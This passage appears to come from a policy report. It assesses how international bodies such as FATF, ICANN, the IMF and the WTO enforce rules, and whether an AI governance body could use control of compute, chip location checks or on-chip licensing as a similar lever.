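The United States began requiring banks to help fight financial crime in 1970, and most other countries have since done the same. Regulators fine banks that fail to screen their customers. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Julia Morse said these fines totalled close to $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered once paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.

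The rules require banks to check riskier customers more closely but don't specify how to identify them. Banks rely heavily on the customer's country, and FATF's list gives them a simple indicator of country risk that they can feed into a computer model. FATF encourages governments to take the grey list into account, though it does not ask for stricter checks on the countries listed. The US Treasury tells American banks to consider the list when they review their policies. A bank that ignored the list would have a weak defence if a payment turned out to be criminal.

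Suppose a large bank earns $200,000 a year by handling foreign payments for a bank in a small country. Checks cost it $50,000, and it estimates a 0.2 per cent chance of a $10 million fine, which is an expected cost of $20,000. That leaves a profit of $130,000. After the FATF puts the country on its grey list, the checks cost $120,000 and the bank puts the chance of a fine at 1 per cent, an expected cost of $100,000. The business now loses $20,000 a year, so the bank raises its fees or closes the account.

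Banks act to protect themselves, so they don't wait for one another the way governments do when deciding whether to retaliate. In the p × q × L test, q can therefore be high even if no government volunteers to impose a penalty. Morse calls the banks' response unofficial market enforcement.

Banks in the listed country then lose business and press their own government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle the money Filipinos abroad send home pushed for reform. Foreign bank lending to the country held up when it was first listed but fell steeply later, especially after FATF threatened to move it to a harsher category. Turkey's case is harder to interpret because it is a full member, and FATF also threatened to suspend its membership before it changed its law.

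### Faster laws against terrorist financing

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. The attacks of 11 September cost al-Qaeda between $300,000 and $500,000, most of which moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged. Many governments then passed laws against terrorist financing, but these often had large gaps. By 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws. FATF issued the first public list under its current system in February 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had strong laws.

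Morse finds that none of the countries FATF listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 per cent of those it never listed. Over 60 months, almost all listed countries adopted one, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. She also finds that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. This is roughly consistent with the percentages if it refers to the chance of adoption in any given month, since multiplying that chance by eight would raise the share of countries adopting a law over 60 months from 25 per cent to about 90 per cent.

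The selection problem differs from the one with the IMF's Article VIII, because FATF chooses which countries to list and picks those with weak rules. One would expect such countries to reform slowly, which makes the result more impressive, but they also had the most left to do. A listing also comes with a detailed plan and deadlines, which might speed up a law without any pressure from banks. The best sign that banks mattered is that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest. Germany and Brazil, which FATF didn't list, took longer than some listed countries.

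### How much money a listing costs

If banks enforce the list, less money should reach the countries on it. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. Their main estimate uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. FATF had grey-listed 28 of the 81. Because listed countries often have other economic problems, and world interest rates also affect capital flows, they used lasso, a statistical method, to choose controls from 2,842 candidate variables, keeping those that best predicted either capital inflows or listing.

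They estimate that grey-listing reduced inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it. GDP here is quarterly, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter. This is a very large effect. Only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate drops to 4.8 per cent if the period is shortened to one quarter on either side of the announcement. Listing episodes make up just 0.7 per cent of the observations, so a few countries' troubles could strongly influence the result.

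Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method with more listed countries and got a much smaller effect. They also looked for a sudden break in the quarter when FATF published its decision, and found a drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of GDP. This is better evidence that the list itself matters, because a country's underlying weaknesses rarely change that suddenly. Other bad news can arrive in the same quarter, though, and without economic controls their estimates for inflows were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

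Kida and Paetzold summarise older studies by Kudrle, by Balakina and colleagues, and by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which disagree even more widely. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) adds to the disagreement.

| Study | Countries (grey-listed) | What it measures | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 (28) | All capital inflows | 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
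| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 (45) | Bank and capital inflows | 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Morse | 39 (10) | Lending by foreign banks | 15–16% |
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | All on the SWIFT payment network | Number of payments received | 7–10% |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 (29) | Bank inflows | No significant effect |
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens | Share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |

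Two other political scientists later reran Morse's analysis of bank lending. Her sample had included only ten listed countries because of gaps in the economic data. The two researchers dropped the economic controls, which had barely affected her result, and could then include 47. The estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable effect on foreign direct investment, portfolio investment or World Bank aid. Compliance specialists told them that banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed data on individual customers, so FATF's list has little influence on them. On this view, governments comply because they expect a punishment that seldom comes. But the researchers' most careful estimate is compatible with anything from a fall in lending of about a third to a rise of about a quarter.

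The evidence as a whole suggests that the average loss is real but well below 7.6 per cent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui find it mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Expecting a loss may be enough to make governments change their laws. A finance minister deciding whether to push a bill through parliament can't wait for economists to agree on the size of the effect. The threat could weaken, though, if governments noticed that their listed neighbours had suffered little.

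### Paper laws, lost bank accounts and favoured states

A government can pass a law to satisfy FATF and then fail to enforce it. In field experiments, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and contacted firms around the world. Mentioning FATF's rules made no significant difference to whether the firms followed them. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Morse reports that terrorist attacks decline after countries adopt comprehensive laws, but accepts that governments already worried about terrorism may take other precautions as well as passing such laws. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

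In its fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, FATF has responded by giving more weight to whether laws work. This should make it harder for countries to pass with laws they don't enforce. It also makes the grades easier to dispute, because experts agree more readily on whether a country has a law than on whether it prosecutes enough people under it.

Another objection is that banks punish people who have done nothing wrong. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, and says that Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had none willing to serve them. Stricter capital rules for banks also contributed to this decline. Charities that send money to conflict zones are also unattractive to banks, because they bring in little profit and require a lot of checking.

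FATF replies that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers, and that governments should not disrupt aid, legitimate charity work or remittances. Kenya's action plan requires the country to revise how it regulates charities so that it does not discourage legitimate activity. FATF narrowed its standard on charities in 2023. In 2024 it changed its listing criteria so that it normally considers the poorest countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk.

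These reforms can reduce the number of poor countries on the list, but FATF can't make a bank keep an unprofitable customer or take one back. Lagarda and Verastegui find that a country recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of its lost inflows after it leaves the list. If a government expects much of the damage to last, it has less reason to finish its reforms.

Critics also accuse FATF of sparing powerful states. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* warns that member countries are politicising the process. No G7 country has been on the grey list, although leaks such as the Panama Papers drew attention to gaps in American rules on trusts and property. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on either list. Neither FATF membership nor EU membership guarantees protection. South Africa and Turkey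 were full FATF members when they were listed, and Agence Europe's *FATF adds Bulgaria to its list of high-risk countries under increased monitoring* shows that Croatia was already on the grey list when Bulgaria was added in October 2023. If FATF favours any group, it seems to be the very largest economies.

### What the method depends on

Listing the United States might achieve little anyway. An international bank can give up its business in a small country at little cost, but hardly any could stop dealing with American banks. The black list also adds little pressure on Iran and North Korea, because sanctions already cut them off from most foreign banking. Both have stayed on it for years. The method works best on countries that rely on foreign banks but bring them little business.

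Banks also need a reason to use the list, and governments provide one by threatening fines. Without that threat, few banks would turn away a profitable customer because of a country's money-laundering laws. FATF's influence therefore depends partly on the legal power of the states that regulate the main financial centres. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes FATF among its models for governing AI, but a new body that published a similar list could not assume that regulators would back it.

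Finally, outsiders need a standard that someone can check for them. A bank in London doesn't have to know anything about Iraqi law, only whether Iraq is on the list. It can rely on the list as long as each listing is based on published criteria and an on-site visit by assessors. If members began to use the list to protect friends or punish rivals, banks would learn less from it about the risk of a fine, and they could rely more on the commercial data that many already buy.

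## What the cases have in common and where they differ

FATF relies on banks to carry out its penalties, while ICANN and the IMF must carry out their own. The organisations also differ in whom they bind and how easily members can leave, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Case | What it withholds or publishes | Who carries out the penalty | Whom it binds | Exit option | Evidence of changed conduct | Typical failure |
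|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN and companies | The right to run or sell generic domains | ICANN | Registries and registrars | Leave the business | Good for .top, weak for the industry | Misses abuse that nobody reports |
| ICANN and governments | A country's place in the root zone | ICANN, in theory | No government | A national naming system | None, because ICANN has never tried | No authority to punish a state |
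| IMF loans | Loan instalments | The IMF, with other lenders following | Borrowers | Other lenders | Mixed | Leniency towards allies and large debtors |
| IMF and WTO reviews | Assessments of policy | Investors and other governments | Nobody has to take the advice | Ignore it | Weak for the IMF, somewhat better for the WTO | Readers don't react |
| IMF Article VIII | Evidence of broken promises | Investors and traders | Members that accept it | Decline to sign | Fair, for a small effect | Those with most to change don't sign |
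| WTO rulings | Rulings, then access to markets | The winning government | All members | Accept retaliation or, since 2019, block the ruling | Good for late compliance until 2019 | Small winners can't retaliate |
| FATF list | Names of countries with weak controls | Banks | In practice, countries that need foreign banks | Do without those banks | Good for new laws, disputed for lost money | Laws that governments don't enforce |

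An organisation that controls a valuable asset isn't always willing to withhold it. ICANN refused to disconnect Russia, and the IMF kept lending to Argentina.

These cases are a biased sample. Organisations become well known partly because they seem to work, and three of the four deal with trade or finance. Research on larger numbers of treaties and organisations helps show how widely the lessons apply.

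### Evidence from many treaties

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a lawyer at York University in Canada, published the first review to combine quantitative studies of treaties across many fields. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises it for policymakers. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. The team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier.

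To compare results as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted them to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut tariffs by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds that a different treaty cut them by 10 points, with a standard error of 5. The first treaty has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second only 2, although the second treaty's estimated effect is five times as large. Z-statistics are therefore better evidence of whether a treaty has any effect than of how large the effect is.

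The review covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. GATT was also associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results of any treaty reviewed, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

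For the five fields outside trade and finance, the team examined whether treaties did better if they provided for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Treaties with enforcement did better, but the team found no such link for the other three features.

In trade and finance, treaties worked with or without enforcement. That seems to conflict with the WTO's experience since 2019, when governments began to block most of the rulings they could. But trade agreements have a built-in penalty, because a government can raise tariffs on a partner that cheats, as China and Canada did in 2025 without waiting for a ruling. The studies are also mostly about years when WTO appeals still worked, because the team's original search ended in July 2014.

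FATF's success does not necessarily contradict the review's finding on transparency. FATF has no treaty, so it falls outside the review. Regulators also tell banks to take FATF's list into account, while a treaty that only requires governments to publish reports gives nobody a comparable reason to act on them. The IMF's budget advice, which governments often ignore, is closer to what the review measured.

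Treaties negotiated by small groups also tended to do better. Those from economic bodies such as the WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think that large groups weaken a treaty's terms to get everyone to agree. The UN talks on plastic pollution, which collapsed again in August 2025, show how hard agreement can be. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who see a wider pattern of many meetings and decisions with little effect. But Poirier accepts that members of small groups may have been like-minded from the start, in which case group size explains little.

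### How far to trust the averages

In their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) did not expect to find any randomised trials. Combining many studies reduces chance error, but if most of the studies have the selection problem, their average will too.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If the governments that sign a human rights treaty are the ones hoping to distract attention from growing repression, the treaty looks harmful. But selection may not explain all of an effect, as Simmons and Hopkins argue about Article VIII.

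The same problem affects the finding on enforcement. Suppose ten groups of governments each sign a river treaty. Five groups are serious about cleaning up their rivers, so they accept penalties and cut pollution by 20 per cent, as they would have done without them. The other five refuse penalties and do nothing. A comparison would show that treaties with penalties cut pollution by 20 percentage points more, even though the penalties changed nothing. But governments may also insist on penalties where they most expect cheating. Those treaties would have done badly without enforcement, so a simple comparison would understate how much enforcement helps.

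Some fields also have far fewer good studies than others. Suppose trade treaties and security treaties both have an average effect of 0.3 on the same scale. With many studies of trade, the standard error might be 0.1, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5. With few studies of security, the standard error might be 0.25, giving an interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. Only the trade result would be statistically significant, although the two effects are equal. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies.

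The 2016 plan already provided for separate results for each field, so the team didn't pick out trade and finance only after seeing which group looked best.

Other evidence is less bleak. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* reports that large statistical studies mostly find little or no effect, but that their methods are controversial. Case studies, which can follow how local activists use a treaty, tend to be more positive. *Global Governance: Fit for Purpose?* (Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues, 2023) concludes that international organisations have often reduced the problems they deal with, in security and human rights as well as trade, but rarely solve them. It also finds rising compliance in trade, financial stability, labour conditions and European integration. However, compliance is sometimes high because states have committed to little. Under the Paris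 Agreement on climate change, each state chooses its own target. States have a good record of meeting these targets, but meeting them is not enough to achieve the agreement's goals.

Hoffman's team also found that a treaty's effects were largest when studies measured them from the date of signature. Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects when measured from ratification and none when measured from the date a treaty came into force. Hoffman attributes this to socialisation, in which governments change their views and habits as they deal with one another and with campaigners during negotiations. If so, penalties that apply only years later should matter little, which is hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement.

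The timing has other possible explanations. Suppose a country's pollution falls from 100 to 90 between signature and ratification, and then to 88. A study would find a fall of 12 if it started at signature, but only 2 if it started at ratification. Socialisation could have caused the early fall, but the government may instead have decided to cut pollution before it signed, as many IMF members lifted restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Or it may have cut pollution early to be ready before any penalties applied. This last possibility would reconcile the two findings.

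Research on signatures gives socialisation some indirect support. Elsig and Milewicz argue that diplomats who take part in negotiations have a reason to back the resulting text, which leads their state to sign. *Signaling by Signature* uses data on 126 environmental agreements to test whether a public signing by several well-informed parties can persuade domestic politicians to ratify. But both studies are about how states join treaties, and a state may join without changing its conduct.

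### Independent staff or a powerful sponsor

The design of a treaty may matter less than who controls the organisation that runs it. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) compares 54 organisations using ratings from the aid agencies of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and from a network of 18 donor countries. The WTO ranked 14th and the IMF 19th. The sample did not include ICANN or FATF.

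Lall thinks the greatest danger to an organisation comes from the governments that created it. They benefit from designing it to serve their common interests, but once it is running, each can gain by using it to serve its own. Staff therefore need enough autonomy to set the agenda, avoid government vetoes and raise money from other sources.

Lall measured each organisation's formal autonomy from its rules and its actual autonomy from a survey of senior officials, and found almost no correlation between the two. An increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy was associated with a rise in an organisation's average rating from the median to the 74th percentile, compared with a rise to only the 52nd for the same increase in formal autonomy.

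Lall attributes an organisation's actual autonomy partly to its alliances with charities, businesses and other international bodies, which have a stake in its work and will defend it against governments. Staff also have more freedom when their tasks are hard for governments to monitor.

Three food agencies in Rome illustrate the argument. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development have similar memberships and governing bodies. The FAO's constitution gives its staff ample independence, but the agency has few strong allies, and large food producers, notably the United States, have used the agency to protect their own farmers. The FAO ranked 44th. The other two have formal rules that restrict their staff more, but they built networks of partners, particularly civil society groups, and ranked 11th and 9th.

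The ratings measure how well donors think an organisation performs, which may differ from how much it changes what governments do. Success may also make an organisation's officials feel freer. Lall accepts that good performance can increase autonomy and tries to separate this statistically from the effect of autonomy on performance, but concedes that the analysis can't fully establish what causes what.

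Organisations that monitor compliance also tended to have lower ratings and less autonomy, though the link with autonomy became statistically uncertain once Lall controlled for other factors. Governments can easily see the work of these organisations, so WTO staff can't shield theirs from interference as easily as the staff of a food agency running projects in remote villages.

A rival view is that an organisation works when a powerful state wants it to. Lall quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argues that the strongest states shape institutions to preserve or increase their own power. FATF offers some support for this. In *Back to Basics* (2023), Daugirdas and Linos accept that fear of losing access to American-controlled markets can lead governments to follow financial rules that the United States favours. Broner, Martin and colleagues, who study how dominant powers affect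 trade, find that two countries tend to sign treaties before trade between them rises. But we would see the same order if the countries had already been planning to trade more.

Daugirdas and Linos, who interviewed a dozen negotiators and officials from international bodies, conclude that FATF needed the support of governments outside its original membership as well as American pressure. FATF removed Russia from its blacklist in 2002 and made it a full member in 2003. In 2005, with Russia's support, the UN Security Council urged all states to follow FATF's recommendations. FATF also built up a permanent staff, now 65 people. When its executive secretary, David Lewis, resigned in 2021, he called a strong and independent staff the best protection against domination by individual states.

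The WTO's Appellate Body is a problem for Lall's argument. It had considerable autonomy in its rulings and many allies, but they couldn't stop one member from disabling it by vetoing appointments. Formal rules may have little effect on average but still be decisive when one of them lets a single government stop an organisation's work.

The United States has helped fund the IMF's loans, and the IMF has treated governments with American support more leniently. A sponsor can therefore give an organisation leverage over governments and also prevent it from using that leverage evenly. Staff autonomy might reduce the favouritism, but it can't replace the sponsor's money.

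### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions for a lever to work, each of which takes a different form depending on the lever.

| Condition | Technical lever | Monetary lever | Reputational lever | Authorised retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asset others need and can't replace | A resource with no working substitute | Money nobody else will lend | The business of those who read the reports | A market the target sells to |
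| Penalties applied alike to strong and weak | The same terms for large and small companies | No extra leniency for allies or large debtors | The same published criteria for every country | Rulings that no member can block |
| Conduct that can be observed | Breaches that leave evidence | Accounts that staff can inspect | A standard outsiders understand | Laws or tariffs that a panel can examine |
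| An executor with its own motive | An organisation that can act at little cost | A lender that can afford to stop paying | Banks or investors protecting themselves | A winner that gains from retaliating |

The p × q × L test multiplies the chance of detection (p), the chance of a penalty (q) and the size of the loss (L). Observable conduct raises p, and an asset that is hard to replace raises L. The motive of whoever carries out the penalty affects q, and equal treatment keeps q from falling when the target is powerful.

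Registrars can't replace the root zone, while a government that can borrow cheaply elsewhere can do without the IMF. But FATF persuaded governments to change their laws even though economists disagree about whether being listed costs a country much money. A government's belief that the loss would be large may be enough to make it comply.

Unequal penalties are easy to overlook in an average compliance rate. Suppose every member would gain 100 by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is 0.8, and the penalty is 400. If small states are penalised in half of detected cases, their expected penalty is 160, which is more than they would gain, so they comply. If large states are penalised in only a tenth of detected cases, their expected penalty is 32, so they break the rule. An organisation with 90 small members and 10 large ones would report 90 per cent compliance, though the large members might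 account for most of the harm.

The IMF's record supports the case for equal treatment, since Stone blamed the poor results of its African programmes partly on leniency towards borrowers with powerful allies. FATF is a counterexample, because smaller countries change their laws to get off its grey list even though it has never put a G7 country on it. An organisation can therefore influence weak states without treating all states equally, but it won't influence the strong ones.

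Rules for oil tankers worked better at least partly because they came to cover equipment that port officials could check. The .top registry fits this pattern less well. ICANN mostly sees only the abuse that others report, but after it threatened to end the registry's contract, the registry found far more abuse on its own. A company that could lose its whole business has reason to look for breaches itself. The organisation overseeing it must still be able to judge whether it is looking hard enough. Otherwise the organisation may get only the appearance of compliance, as FATF does from governments that pass laws but don't enforce them.

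Banks have a motive to act on FATF's list because they fear fines. Antigua had the right to retaliate against the United States, but higher tariffs would mainly have hurt Antiguans. ICANN ended Trustname's contract although it had little to gain, so an organisation may not need a strong motive to carry out a penalty when doing so would barely harm it. The IMF, by contrast, could have lost billions by stopping payments to Argentina.

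Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. When others carry out an organisation's penalties in their own interest, they rarely treat everyone alike. Banks drop small countries and keep large ones, and the European Union could threaten American exports in its dispute over steel in a way that Antigua could not in its dispute over gambling. An organisation that carries out its own penalties can be more even-handed, but it bears the burden of enforcement, which is heaviest when the target is large.

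An asset that is hard to replace also gives powerful states more reason to control it or build their own. The United States guards its veto over IMF quotas, and Russia has built a copy of the naming system. ICANN has refused to use the root zone against any state, which may have helped keep nearly all states in it but also left ICANN with no way to penalise a government that breaks the rules.

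## Could an AI body hold a technical lever?

ICANN can discipline a registry because the registry needs an entry in the root zone and can get one only through ICANN. An AI body would have a similar lever if it controlled something that developers of advanced AI need and can't replace. In most proposals, this lever is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide; suppliers can refuse to sell chips; and the number of operations in a training run is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do.

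### Machines, chips, cloud accounts and models

Supply is most concentrated at the first step, chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government already stops ASML from selling them to China. A state that can't buy these machines can try to develop its own or get by with older ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. It also argues that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they had to. A halt would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

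Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips. Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted their export to China, and it can refuse a licence. A developer without a licence can buy weaker chips in larger numbers, turn to a domestic maker, smuggle chips in, or rent them in another country.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips and can close a customer's account at once. For billing, they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software using such data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has tested it systematically on customers who disguise their work. A customer who loses an account can split the work between other providers, move to a country with looser rules or buy chips. Plenty of compute is outside the leading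 AI companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

The last candidate is access to the leading models. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep these models on servers they own or rent, so they can cut off a user immediately. But the user can switch to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The user then loses only the difference in quality between the original model and the best substitute, and a company or state that trains its own leading models loses nothing.

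### A shared list and a private machine

The root zone is valuable because nearly everyone uses the same one. An AI chip needs power, cooling and software, but nobody else has to recognise it, so it works equally well for an owner who has broken the rules.

Withholding chips therefore takes effect slowly. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and plans to buy another 50,000 a year. If suppliers cut it off after a breach, it would have two-thirds of the chips it planned to have after one year, and a third after four years. By contrast, a top-level domain that disappeared from the root zone would stop working within days. In the p × q × L test, L (the size of the loss) is small at first and grows over several years, during which the state can look for other suppliers.

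No neutral organisation controls any of the four resources either. Companies own them, and the governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea regulate the companies at the supply chain's bottlenecks. An AI body would have a lever only if these governments agreed to withhold supplies when it asked, for example through export bans tied to certification. They could stop cooperating when a decision went against them or an ally.

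### Checking where chips are

A body would have to know who has chips before it could withhold them from rule-breakers. One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it responds to a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer correctly. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slower answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested.

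*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that location checks would cost under $1 million for software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers, which is very little for a company like Nvidia. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own, which customers can choose to use. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

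The method does not work on chips in transit or in a warehouse. An owner could also use unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take over the server. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate location checks as highly feasible within two to four years, but doubt that the built-in software on current chips is protected well enough. Someone also has to act on the results, because even a perfect location check only produces a report, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out in proposing a chip that would enforce the limits itself.

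Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff time, and owners can fake what the inspectors see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines run.

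A cheaper alternative is to pick chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. If an owner has secretly moved 10 per cent of its chips abroad, a request for 20 chips has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). This would raise p, the chance of detection, at little expense, but it requires a registry of who owns which chip, which BIS does not have.

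### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could also count its own operations, or stop working if it lacked approval. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposed design would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would fail if the allowance ran out before a regulator renewed it. In a milder version, the chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired.

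Such hardware would make chips more like domain names, because an owner would depend on continued approval. But people who run resolvers choose the common root freely, while a chip buyer would always prefer a chip without an off-switch. A government that feared the off-switch would have a strong reason to pay for chips that lack one, as Russia paid for its own naming system. Some designs would require several governments to consent before a chip could be disabled. This might reassure buyers, but it could also let one government protect an ally by refusing consent.

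| Method | Maturity in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | In use | Expensive, and owners can stage visits |
| Random recall of chips | Untried for export controls | Needs a registry of owners |
| Location by response time | Early versions | Works only once chips are online |
| Counting operations on the chip | Research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Research | Buyers and governments will resist |
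| Joint approval of each training run | Concept only | No plan for a government that doesn't respond |

The methods that would give a body the most control are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a body could mostly just gather information, which raises p but gives it nothing to withhold.

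### What verification has needed elsewhere

Inspectors already do similar work under arms agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong powers of inspection. Its evidence includes the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed more than 50,000 people while the country belonged to a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and defectors revealed the programme.

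Inspections have also missed violations. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed the breach afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald add that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because it concentrated on individual facilities. An AI body that inspected only the data centres governments had told it about could make the same mistake.

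The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the strongest right of access. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the target can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Because inspections go ahead by default, a single government can't block one the way the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

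Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has much power to punish the violations it finds. The IAEA reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria from stronger penalties. Inspection rights can also end abruptly. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022 and later suspended the treaty that allowed them, citing Western support for Ukraine.

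Five cases can't show how much difference verification makes, and the selection problem applies here too, because governments with little to hide are more willing to admit inspectors. But the organisation didn't control the supply of uranium, chemicals or weapons in any of the five cases. An AI body with a real technical lever would have more power than any of these organisations.

### A shrinking target

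Any control on compute has to specify how much of it is dangerous, and that amount falls as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their results on 38 tests, and described each model's capability C with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same training method and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore reduce F by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

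At this rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The rate is very uncertain. It depends heavily on which Llama family k is taken from, and estimates range from no improvement to a fifty-fold one.

| Operations needed for the same capability | At 4× a year (Llama 2) | At 6× a year (central estimate) | At 20× a year (Llama 3.1) |
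|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| In one year | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| In two years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

These numbers matter because small data centres are easier to hide. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a developer trains for 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips. At the central rate, reaching the same capability would take about 5,400 chips a year later and 900 after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Within a year, a data centre large enough to reach the same capability could therefore be small enough for satellites to miss.

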